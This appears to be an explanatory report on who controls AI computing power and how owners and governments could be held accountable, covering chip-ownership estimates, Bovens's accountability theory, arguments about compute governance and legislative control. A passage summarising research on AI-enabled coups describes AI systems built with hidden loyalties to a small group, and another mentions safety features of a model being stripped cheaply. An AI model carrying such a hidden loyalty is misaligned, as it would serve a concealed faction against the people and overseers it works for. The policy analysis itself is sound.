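# Accountability for control of computing power

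## Computing power, its owners and what accountability means

Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the capacity to carry out calculations. Building and running AI systems takes an enormous amount of it, nearly all from specialised chips in data centres. A few American companies own most of these chips, and governments increasingly decide where companies may sell them and who may use them. Accountability for control of computing power concerns what obliges these companies and governments to explain their use of that control to someone who can question the explanation, judge it and act on the judgement.

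Compute attracts this attention partly because a public authority can feasibly regulate it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collective ways to govern AI, restates a 2024 argument by Sastry and colleagues that compute is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and that very few firms design and make the chips. The same concentration also puts considerable power in few hands, which is why people ask whom the owners answer to.

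### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia designs most of those in use. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, explains that GPUs have an advantage over ordinary processors because they perform many calculations at the same time. Google designs its own alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU), for the large matrix operations central to AI models.

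One chip is of little use for a leading model. Developers therefore link thousands of them into a cluster that works on a single task. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, and most of the figures below are its work.)

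Clusters are mainly used for training and inference. In training, a model processes massive amounts of text, images or other data and learns to recognise patterns and make predictions. In inference, the finished model does something for a user, such as answering a question. According to the USCC, training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, particularly a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Inference also uses a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many developers now also let their models compute for longer before answering.

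Discussions of compute use three measures. The first is the total work in a training run, counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The second is capacity, the rate at which chips can do such work, which Epoch expresses in H100-equivalents. Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The third measure is electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts, which researchers use as a stand-in when a company discloses its electricity capacity but not its chips.

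The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as reported in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An H100's rated speed is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 chips would need about six days. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their rated speed. Conversions between chip types are also rough. Epoch AI warns that chips differ in memory and software, so an H100-equivalent from one manufacturer may do more or less for a given job than one from another.

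### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known in the industry as the hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of those to Google's own TPUs. All mainland Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

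The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute reached China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. The top of that range would more than double China's share and could put it ahead of Meta, which owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. China would still be far behind the five hyperscalers combined.

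Epoch estimates chip ownership from chip sales rather than from a register of owners, and it infers those sales mainly from what manufacturers tell investors about revenue. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the division against each company's capital spending. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, it runs a simulation that repeatedly draws values for each of them, and reports the median result with a range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

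Epoch AI keeps revising its estimates. Its newsletter put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%, but its data page now gives 71%, up from 63%. In March 2026 it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million to incorporate figures that Amazon had disclosed. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36%. The five companies' combined share is probably more reliable than any single company's, because Nvidia discloses roughly what the big buyers account for as a group, while outsiders have to guess the split. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria, and some of the data centres it credits to one company belong partly to outside investors.

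Owning compute and using it are different things, and the best-known AI developers own very little. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs draw on their parents' chips but share them with advertising systems and, in Google's case, with paying cloud customers. In September 2026 Epoch AI published these estimates of what five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025:

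| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, partly with investors |

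*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis Epoch AI labels as more tentative than its usual data work, puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% and the five developers' combined share at probably less than half. The combined share depends on how many of the chips sold had been installed. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the medians in the table add up to 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to about half, though a longer delay would also lower the figures for DeepMind and Meta. These numbers are a year old, and the market roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the rest, and SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and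 Google.

The evidence behind the table varies in quality. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from its reported cloud bill gives nearly the same result for 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. For DeepMind, the main evidence is a remark by the finance chief of Google's parent company that around half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business, and Epoch acknowledges that the rest involves "significant guesswork".

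The best public information about who controls computing power comes from earnings calls, leaks and simulation. Several companies can also share control of a single site. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the capacity but, Epoch AI believes, holds no stake in it. It is not obvious who would have to explain if something went wrong there.

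### What makes a power-holder accountable

The most useful definition of accountability for this report comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines it as a relationship between an actor, here the power-holder, and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a minister or even a journalist.

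The relationship has three stages. The actor first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and any consequences follow. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later academic account, divides the process in much the same way.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some would call a relationship accountable if the actor reports on its conduct, justifies it and debates it, even with no prospect of a penalty. Bovens insists that a penalty must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information without commitment. He uses the word "consequences" to include a minister's resignation, a veto, a ruined reputation and rewards, as well as fines. The forum need not impose the consequences itself.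 An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. The dispute matters for compute because, without the requirement of possible consequences, many courteous exchanges between AI companies and officials would qualify as accountability.

Several related ideas are mistaken for accountability, most often transparency. A company that publishes the size of its data centres is being transparent, but nobody in particular has to scrutinise the figures. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for a forum to work, but not as enough for accountability without one.

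Control is broader than accountability. A government that bans the sale of a chip to a foreign buyer controls the seller's conduct, but the ban does not by itself require anyone to justify their actions. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, while orders, budgets and laws direct conduct in advance. But the two can overlap. Bovens counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences of accountability, and notes that parliaments may oblige ministers to defend a position before they go to a meeting in Brussels. A chip licence can therefore be a bare permission, or it can require the applicant to explain its plans to an official who may refuse.

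Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, break accountability into responsibility for an act, answerability for it, and liability to sanction. In their account, an actor is answerable only if it is able and willing to give its reasons and someone else is entitled to demand them. A cloud company might be morally responsible for what a customer did with its chips but not answerable for it, if no one had any right to ask about it.

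Voluntary cooperation is the hardest to classify. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose an obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward and not be free to give whatever account it likes. Whether one of the cases below counts as accountability depends on how one reconciles those two statements.

This narrow definition leaves out things people reasonably want, such as consulting those affected by a decision, but one can check whether an arrangement meets it. That check is nearly impossible with broader uses of the word, in which "accountable" means roughly fair, open and well-behaved.

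### Companies before the state, and the state before the public

The word "accountability" has described two relations, both of which matter for compute. Bovens, following the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, traces it to 1085, when William I held his subjects to account by requiring the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. In modern usage the direction has almost completely reversed, and citizens hold the authorities to account.

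When a company must tell a government what chips it holds and what it does with them, the company is the actor in Bovens's definition of accountability, and a regulator, ministry or court is the forum. Bovens wrote about public bodies, so applying the definition to private firms stretches it somewhat, but this seems defensible. The definition does not require the forum to have delegated power to the actor. Courts judge officials they never appointed, and they can judge companies on the same basis. Unlike an official, a private owner has no standing duty to explain its conduct, so a law or contract has to create one.

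The state also holds power over compute and must answer for it. Sometimes the state owns the machines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes how the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools publicly owned supercomputers across European countries and, since a 2024 amendment, has offered capacity for AI training through its AI Factories. More often the state controls machines that belong to others. According to Epoch AI, official Nvidia exports to China paused after the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, at least on paper. Officials who can redirect the supply of a country's most advanced chips with one decision are actors in Bovens's sense, and their forums are the legislature, the courts and the public.

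Bovens describes political accountability as a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to whoever delegated the power. Every link except the two ends is therefore both an actor, which gives an account, and a forum, which judges one. For example, an export-licensing office judges the chip company, and the minister and the legislature ought to judge the office in turn.

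The consequences differ between the two relations. A state can fine a company, refuse it a licence or prosecute it. But when Bovens surveyed European countries, most gave their own public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted that both central and local government could be criminally liable. Officials mostly face political or administrative consequences, such as a hostile committee, a court that annuls their decision or the loss of their post.

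Imposing a strong duty on companies but a weak one on the state could leave the public worse off than before. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of technical controls on chips, repeats a warning from Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse tools such as chip registries. A register of every large cluster lets a regulator find a dangerous project, but a government could use it equally well to find a political opponent's project.

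### Three cases that test the definition

If a company publishes a detailed annual report on its data centres and takes no questions, the report may be accurate and useful, but it is not accountability, because no forum can question the company and no judgement follows. Bovens does allow journalists and the public to count as an informal forum, and bad publicity as a consequence. The footnotes of the same article contain an encouraging example: Dutch and British school inspectors put their reports online, and although few parents seem to act on them, head teachers feel increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public. But inspectors wrote those reports, and a company that chooses its own subjects and figures runs much less risk of embarrassment.

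Nvidia's earnings calls meet nearly every element of the definition of accountability, since executives discuss revenue, analysts can question them and investors can sell their shares. But on these calls the company is accountable only to investors, and only about returns. Much of what outsiders know about the distribution of compute is a by-product of this reporting, and investors interested in profit have little reason to ask what anyone is using the chips for.

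A regulator that licenses large clusters in secret can still hold companies accountable if each applicant must explain itself, answer questions and accept a possible refusal. Whether the regulator is itself accountable depends on who else can see its files. It can be accountable without publishing them, because Bovens requires the forum to be informed but not public. Loi and Spielkamp similarly distinguish accountability directly to the public, through open information, from accountability through auditors who have access that the public lacks, and they hold that either can be genuine. A legislative committee that reads the licences behind closed doors and can cut the regulator's budget would meet Bovens's definition, at least for the regulator's accountability to the committee, though voters would still find it hard to judge the committee. If no committee, court or auditor has access, officials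 control the companies without being accountable to anyone.

The last case is a company that submits its models and computing plans for outside testing but may withdraw whenever it likes. Testers can ask hard questions and publish a harsh verdict, so they appear to act as a forum. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions to six ways of governing AI, and also required the forum to be independent and have a record of enforcement. Rost gave the top mark for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI, since the agency can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation, and described the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the contrast is hard to dispute.

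The weakness of a voluntary testing scheme is that a company can leave without consequence. Joining by choice is probably not the problem, since doctors choose their profession but cannot refuse its disciplinary tribunals and keep practising. A testing scheme gains some of the force of an obligation if a company that leaves it loses a government contract or must defend its departure before a legislature. Without such consequences, the company can stop cooperating as soon as it finds the testers' findings intolerable.

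### Five questions for any device

Bovens classifies accountability arrangements by who gives the account, to whom, about what, and why they feel obliged to give it. For compute, the cases above suggest a slightly different list of questions, which applies equally to a licence, a reporting duty, an inspection or a power to shut down a data centre.

1. Who answers? Bovens calls the difficulty of picking out one actor among many contributors "the problem of many hands", and Abilene is a fair specimen. A law can place the duty on the chips' owner, on the operator of the site or on the developer that uses them, and each choice leaves gaps. Within an organisation, the duty can fall on the body as a whole, on its head, or on individuals according to what each of them did.

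2. To whom? There has to be an identifiable forum with the right to ask questions. Several forums may have that right and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An export office and a competition authority could look at the same cluster and want opposite things from its owner.

3. On what information? It matters whether the forum relies on the company's own declaration or can check it, and whether it learns about chips, electricity or the work done with them. Epoch's range for DeepMind, from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, gives an idea of how little a capable outsider can establish without a right to the facts.

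4. With what consequence? A penalty can work without anyone using it, provided the actor believes that someone might. For a company it could be a fine or the loss of access to chips; for an official, an annulled decision or the end of a career.

5. Who checks the forum? A regulator with power over compute is itself a power-holder, so the first four questions apply to it in turn, and then to whoever oversees it, until the chain reaches people whom voters can remove.

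## The argument for public accountability over compute

The argument that those who control compute should answer to the public has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute confers economic and military power.
2. A few companies and governments control most of it.
3. Public authorities are able to govern it.
4. Concentrated power that answers to nobody is dangerous, unjust or both.
5. Those who control compute should therefore answer publicly for how they use that control.

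The argument is for accountability to a forum, in Bovens's sense, and leaves open whether companies or states should own the chips. Every premise has critics, and some of their objections narrow the conclusion considerably.

### Compute as a strategic resource

People who think compute confers power often call it a strategic resource, a label that governments have long used loosely. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a usable definition. An asset is strategic if a nation's welfare in competition with other states depends on it, and if firms and military organisations, left to themselves, will not look after it as the nation needs. They write this as a product:

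Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Nationalisation here means how much the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, for example, but most states can easily make or buy them. Basic medical research brings large benefits, but they spread to every country.

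Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality. Some industries, such as aircraft engines, have barriers to entry so high that latecomers struggle to catch up. Some technologies, such as railways in the nineteenth century, raise productivity across an economy in ways their builders cannot charge for. Other goods have few suppliers and few substitutes, so an enemy can cut off the supply. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and the British blockade kept them from Germany's explosives makers. Oil and computer chips involve all three kinds of externality.

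Ding and Dafoe also describe what can happen when a single private firm makes such a good. In 1988 the American company Avtex announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. It was the only producer of the rayon fibres used in American missiles and rockets, and the available supply would have run out before another source could be certified. Government and aerospace officials negotiated a deal to keep it open. Avtex had made an ordinary commercial decision, with no obligation to consider how closing would affect missile production.

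*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares compute to oil and steelmaking capacity. The comparison works better in some respects than others.

Compute is scarce. IAPS points out that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation, but this increase overstates the shortage because newer GPUs also do far more work. Waiting times are better evidence. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders.

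Oil and compute differ most in durability. Industrial economies burn so much oil that they can hardly stockpile it. That is why the American embargo of 1941 did such damage to Japan, which bought 80% of its oil from the United States. Chips last, as steel mills do, so a country that can no longer buy them can keep using the ones it has. An embargo on chips therefore takes years to do serious harm, as the old chips fall behind newer ones. The computing a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, according to the estimates Sastry and colleagues cite. But nobody can store computing time, so a customer who rents it can lose access overnight if the cloud company refuses service. A developer that rents all its compute is therefore closer to Japan's position in 1941 than a country with its own data centres is.

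All three resources have substitutes, but these have drawbacks. Britain could have kept its navy on domestic coal, but Churchill had to weigh the security of that supply against the greater speed and range of oil-burning ships. A developer without the best chips can use more chips of a lower grade, or better algorithms.

Private companies have made both steel and chips, but steelmaking became standardised and spread to many countries, and by the 1990s it had lost much of its strategic importance. Advanced chipmaking still depends on a handful of private firms, several of them outside the United States, so a government that wants to control compute must usually work through companies it does not own. The history of steel also suggests that special controls on compute should not outlast the conditions that justified them.

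Some critics reply that compute is only one of several inputs to AI, and that having less of it can even help. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that American export controls had pushed Chinese companies towards more efficient training. By then the Chinese developer DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS answers that developers spend such savings on larger models and more users, and that companies would be selling their chips if scarcity were an advantage. This is a convincing case that extra compute is valuable. It does not show that compute gives a company power without skilled people and data, but the argument for accountability does not depend on that.

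More importantly, calling a resource "strategic" justifies only government attention to it. Ding and Dafoe warn against leaping from the label to an industrial policy. In one case they describe, the United States designated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic in 1986 and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were beginning to reduce American dependence on Japan. Officials who call a resource strategic also need someone to question them.

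### Few controllers, and whether competition law is enough

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the supply chain behind them is even more concentrated. IAPS estimates Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 95%. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each of these companies can refuse a customer, and a government with authority over the company can make it do so.

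The premise is true only of high-end AI chips, so the argument does not justify oversight of laptops. Sastry and colleagues described control over computing in general as fairly widely distributed, and estimated that data-centre AI chips were roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

If concentration is the problem, competition law looks like the natural remedy. Competition authorities already have powers over mergers, cartels and the abuse of market power, and a customer with six possible suppliers has much less to fear from any one of them. Republican political theorists accept part of this case for competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* notes an argument that well-ordered markets can reduce one person's arbitrary power over another.

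But competition law cannot easily create rivals to ASML, whose most advanced machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. It also does little to prevent harm to third parties. If six cloud companies compete for a customer who intends to build something dangerous, the customer has six chances to find a willing seller. Sastry and colleagues warn that providers who decide for themselves whom to serve have a profit motive to be too lenient.

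The argument also has an internal tension, because the concentration that makes compute companies powerful makes them easy to supervise. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects new chips to become substantially harder to track if production spreads to more firms. Breaking up the industry could therefore reduce each company's power while making the industry as a whole harder to govern.

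The objection limits the conclusion. Competition law may well be enough for ordinary commercial grievances, such as an unfair price or a refusal to supply, and a special compute regulator would add little. The case for going beyond competition law depends on dangers that would remain in a competitive market.

### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues find four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI.

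- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before networking and cooling, and a large data centre needs permits, a power supply and up to several billion dollars. Some sites may be underground or inside other industrial buildings, however, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing.
- **Excludability.** Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Ideas are harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.
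- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** With so few companies designing and making advanced chips, a government can act at a small number of points.

These properties allow three uses. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for example through reports of large training runs. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what, as when a government subsidises access for academic researchers. Enforcement means using control of chips to make people follow a rule, for example by cutting off a developer's access to compute if it breaks the rule.

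Of visibility, allocation and enforcement, only visibility directly resembles accountability, because it gives a forum information. Allocation and enforcement are powers, and whoever holds them has something to answer for. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" broadly, to include decision-makers at AI companies. Their four properties explain how someone could govern compute but leave open who should.

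Governments regulate the use of most finished products, but AI activity is easier to find during training, when it is still large. Sastry and colleagues argue that running a copy of a finished model takes only a few dozen chips or so, and that developers can leak models and thieves can steal them. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single cluster of only a few to run.

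### The objection from more efficient algorithms

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the reduction at about threefold a year and adds that automating AI research could speed this up. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

At its rated speed for 16-bit operations, an H100 would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after about seven years a single H100 could train an equally capable model in one year. If it fell sixtyfold a year, this would be possible after less than two years. This arithmetic ignores memory limits and the gap between rated and real speeds, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become useless. Barnett thinks governing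 AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

AI capability also depends less and less on large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists ways to get more from a model without a large new run. A developer can let the model compute for longer on each question, train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that monitoring inference instead would have the same problem, because the compute needed for highly capable inference is also falling.

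Sastry and colleagues reply by distinguishing absolute from relative capability. Matching last year's best model takes less and less compute, but building this year's best model takes more and more, as long as larger training runs keep producing better results. The leading developers would therefore remain few and dependent on huge clusters.

Even with this reply, efficiency weakens the safety case for governing compute much more than the case based on unequal power. Power over other people is mostly relative, so a company or government with far better AI than everyone else has an advantage even if last year's systems run on a laptop. But a model's danger often doesn't depend on how it compares with other models. A model that can help someone design a pathogen remains dangerous after ten better models have appeared.

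Governments could respond by monitoring ever smaller clusters, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that they would need to, but this would bring more people under supervision each time. Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress, but according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), only very tight caps on compute would slow it dramatically. Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion to the critics and urges governments to act soon, while they still can. That is reasonable if the danger is as great as Barnett believes. Either way, thresholds need regular revision, and Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year.

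### Power that answers to nobody

The claim that unaccountable power is dangerous or unjust combines three arguments that people often treat as one. Each is an objection to something different and requires a different forum for accountability.

In republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, freedom means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's test for domination, which is whether one party can interfere in another's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time.

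Hamilton applies the test to social media and advertising algorithms, but it also fits compute well. A cloud company can interfere with a customer by disconnecting it. Whether it can do so at will and with impunity depends on the contract, the courts and the customer's alternatives. A developer with three large suppliers is in a much better position than a university laboratory with one. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to use their power for political purposes. On the republican view, this restraint reflects well on the providers but has no bearing on their customers' freedom, which depends on whether the providers could interfere at will and with impunity.

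Defenders of a simpler idea of liberty object that the republican view is just a complicated way of asking how likely interference is. They see little loss of freedom if a cloud company almost never cuts anyone off. Republican theorists reply that a person with a benevolent master is still unfree, and that the remedy is to reduce the master's power. Whichever side is right, customers who build a business on rented compute have reason to want some protection, because both how likely they are to lose access and whether they can object matter to them.

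This complaint belongs in a forum that the dependent party can use, such as a court, tribunal or regulator that hears appeals. A secret report to a minister would not help a laboratory that has lost its chips.

**Seizures of power.** *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that seizing a country has usually required many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems take over enough military and government work, a small group could seize power without these people. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others go on to use, or one group could gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

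Public accountability over compute helps most against the risk of exclusive access to AI, because whoever controls the largest clusters can run the most AI workers and deny the same capacity to rivals. It helps less against hidden loyalties, because a register of chips would show that a company had trained a large model but not whom the model would obey. Addressing that risk requires auditing the model itself.

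Heads of government could attempt such a coup, as could company executives, so an office under the sole control of the president or prime minister cannot be the only forum for accountability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buying military AI from several suppliers. The argument is speculative, since no one has carried out such a coup. But it holds even if a coup is unlikely, because a successful one would be hard to reverse.

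**Public safety.** A developer may cause a catastrophe without wanting power over anyone. Fines and lawsuits normally discourage carelessness, but they come after the harm is done. Sastry and colleagues reserve compute controls for harms so large that no company could pay for them. Barnett adds that a government may be unable to undo the training of a dangerous model. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which take up about a terabyte for the leading open models. Anyone holding the weights can copy them, and no state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

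Public accountability over compute calls for a technically expert body that can question developers before training begins and stop a run if their answers are bad. A parliament debating last year's report would be too late to do either. The body may also need an international counterpart, since a country that restrains its own developers will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same.

Compute would still be a poor guide to some of these dangers, so other rules have to cover them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues concede that a specialised biological model of that size could be harmful and that compute controls could miss it. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

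### The state as the greater danger

The most serious objection is that, even if nearly everything so far is right, making companies answer to the state replaces a manageable danger with a worse one. On this view, several powerful companies can at least check one another, but a government that controls compute also has police, prisons and an army, and has no competitor inside its borders.

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that powerful companies could capture the regulator and use it for their own ends. A way to disable chips remotely could fall into the wrong hands. Under the far-reaching regime Barnett describes, governments would move every AI cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and restrict some kinds of AI research. To enforce those restrictions, they might track researchers and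 interview them regularly about their work.

One reply is that states already control compute through export rules, and removing the duties on companies would leave that power in place. The realistic choice is often whether officials must explain their decisions.

A second reply comes from republican theory, which treats arbitrary power as a threat whether a company or a government holds it. Officials can still have discretion under this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US Federal Reserve. Congress gives it wide discretion over monetary policy, but this need not reduce freedom, provided the bank answers for the goals it serves and the means it uses. Officials should have to give public reasons, everyone in society should have an equal opportunity to object, and impartial bodies should hear the objections. Sastry and colleagues propose similar protections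 for compute, including judicial review, internal inspectors general and protection for whistleblowers.

These replies work only where the protections exist. In a country without independent courts or a legislature that can defy the executive, the argument gives little reason to give the government new powers over compute, even if its companies behave badly. In any country, the argument supports a duty to report large clusters more strongly than a switch that can turn them off, because abuse of the switch would do more damage. The objection is also a reason not to gather all advanced AI into one government project, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise avoiding unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

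Foreign buyers pose a harder problem. When an American official refuses a licence to export chips, Congress and the courts may be able to question the decision, and American voters can eventually punish it. The foreign university or company that wanted the chips may have no vote and little chance of a hearing. Hamilton notes that republican thinkers have worried about states dominating one another as well as about rulers dominating citizens. Even strict accountability at home does not address domination between states.

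## Votes by legislatures on money, arms and chips

A legislature can control the executive (the head of government, ministers and officials) through two kinds of vote. Under consent in advance, the executive cannot use a power, or loses it on a fixed date, unless the legislature votes to approve or renew it. Under a veto, the executive may carry out its decision unless the legislature votes to stop it.

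Legislatures take no action on most matters, so the effect of inaction is important. When the executive needs consent in advance, it cannot proceed until the legislature approves, which gives the legislature a chance to demand explanations. When the legislature has only a veto, the executive can proceed unless opponents assemble a majority before a deadline. England and the United States used consent in advance for money and armies. Congress has only a veto over arms sales, and in December 2026 it was close to adopting a similar arrangement for AI chips.

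### Money and armies

The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to raise money or keep a peacetime standing army without Parliament's consent. Parliament had just replaced James II, who had built up a large army, with William III and Mary II. The declaration alone would not have restrained a king with soldiers, but William also needed money for a war with France. Parliament granted much of it for short periods, so he had to keep asking for more.

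The Mutiny Acts applied the same idea to military discipline. Parliament passed the first in 1689, after a regiment mutinied at Ipswich. It let courts-martial punish mutiny and desertion, even with death, but it expired after about seven months. Ordinary English law gave officers no such power in peacetime, so if the act lapsed, an officer who had a deserter shot could in principle be tried for murder. Parliament renewed the act nearly every year until 1879, and kept an annual vote on army discipline until 1955.

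The Mutiny Acts probably mattered less than Parliament's control of the army's funding. Parliament let the act lapse for several years from 1698, and the army survived. But in 1699 Parliament cut William's army in England to 7,000 men and made him send his Dutch guards home. He gave way because he could not pay for a larger force himself.

The US Constitution has similar rules. The Appropriations Clause lets officials spend money from the Treasury only if Congress has passed a law providing it. Another clause forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 26 that this limit would force Congress to debate the army and vote on it in front of the electorate at least every two years. Today Congress votes on military funding every year, and nobody expects it to abolish the army. The vote is useful mainly because members can attach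 conditions to money the executive badly wants.

### When the executive ignores the vote

In the early 1970s President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had provided for programmes he disliked, a practice called impoundment. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress and may hold the money back for 45 days of congressional session. The president must then release the money unless Congress has passed a law agreeing to the cancellation. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, can sue to enforce this.

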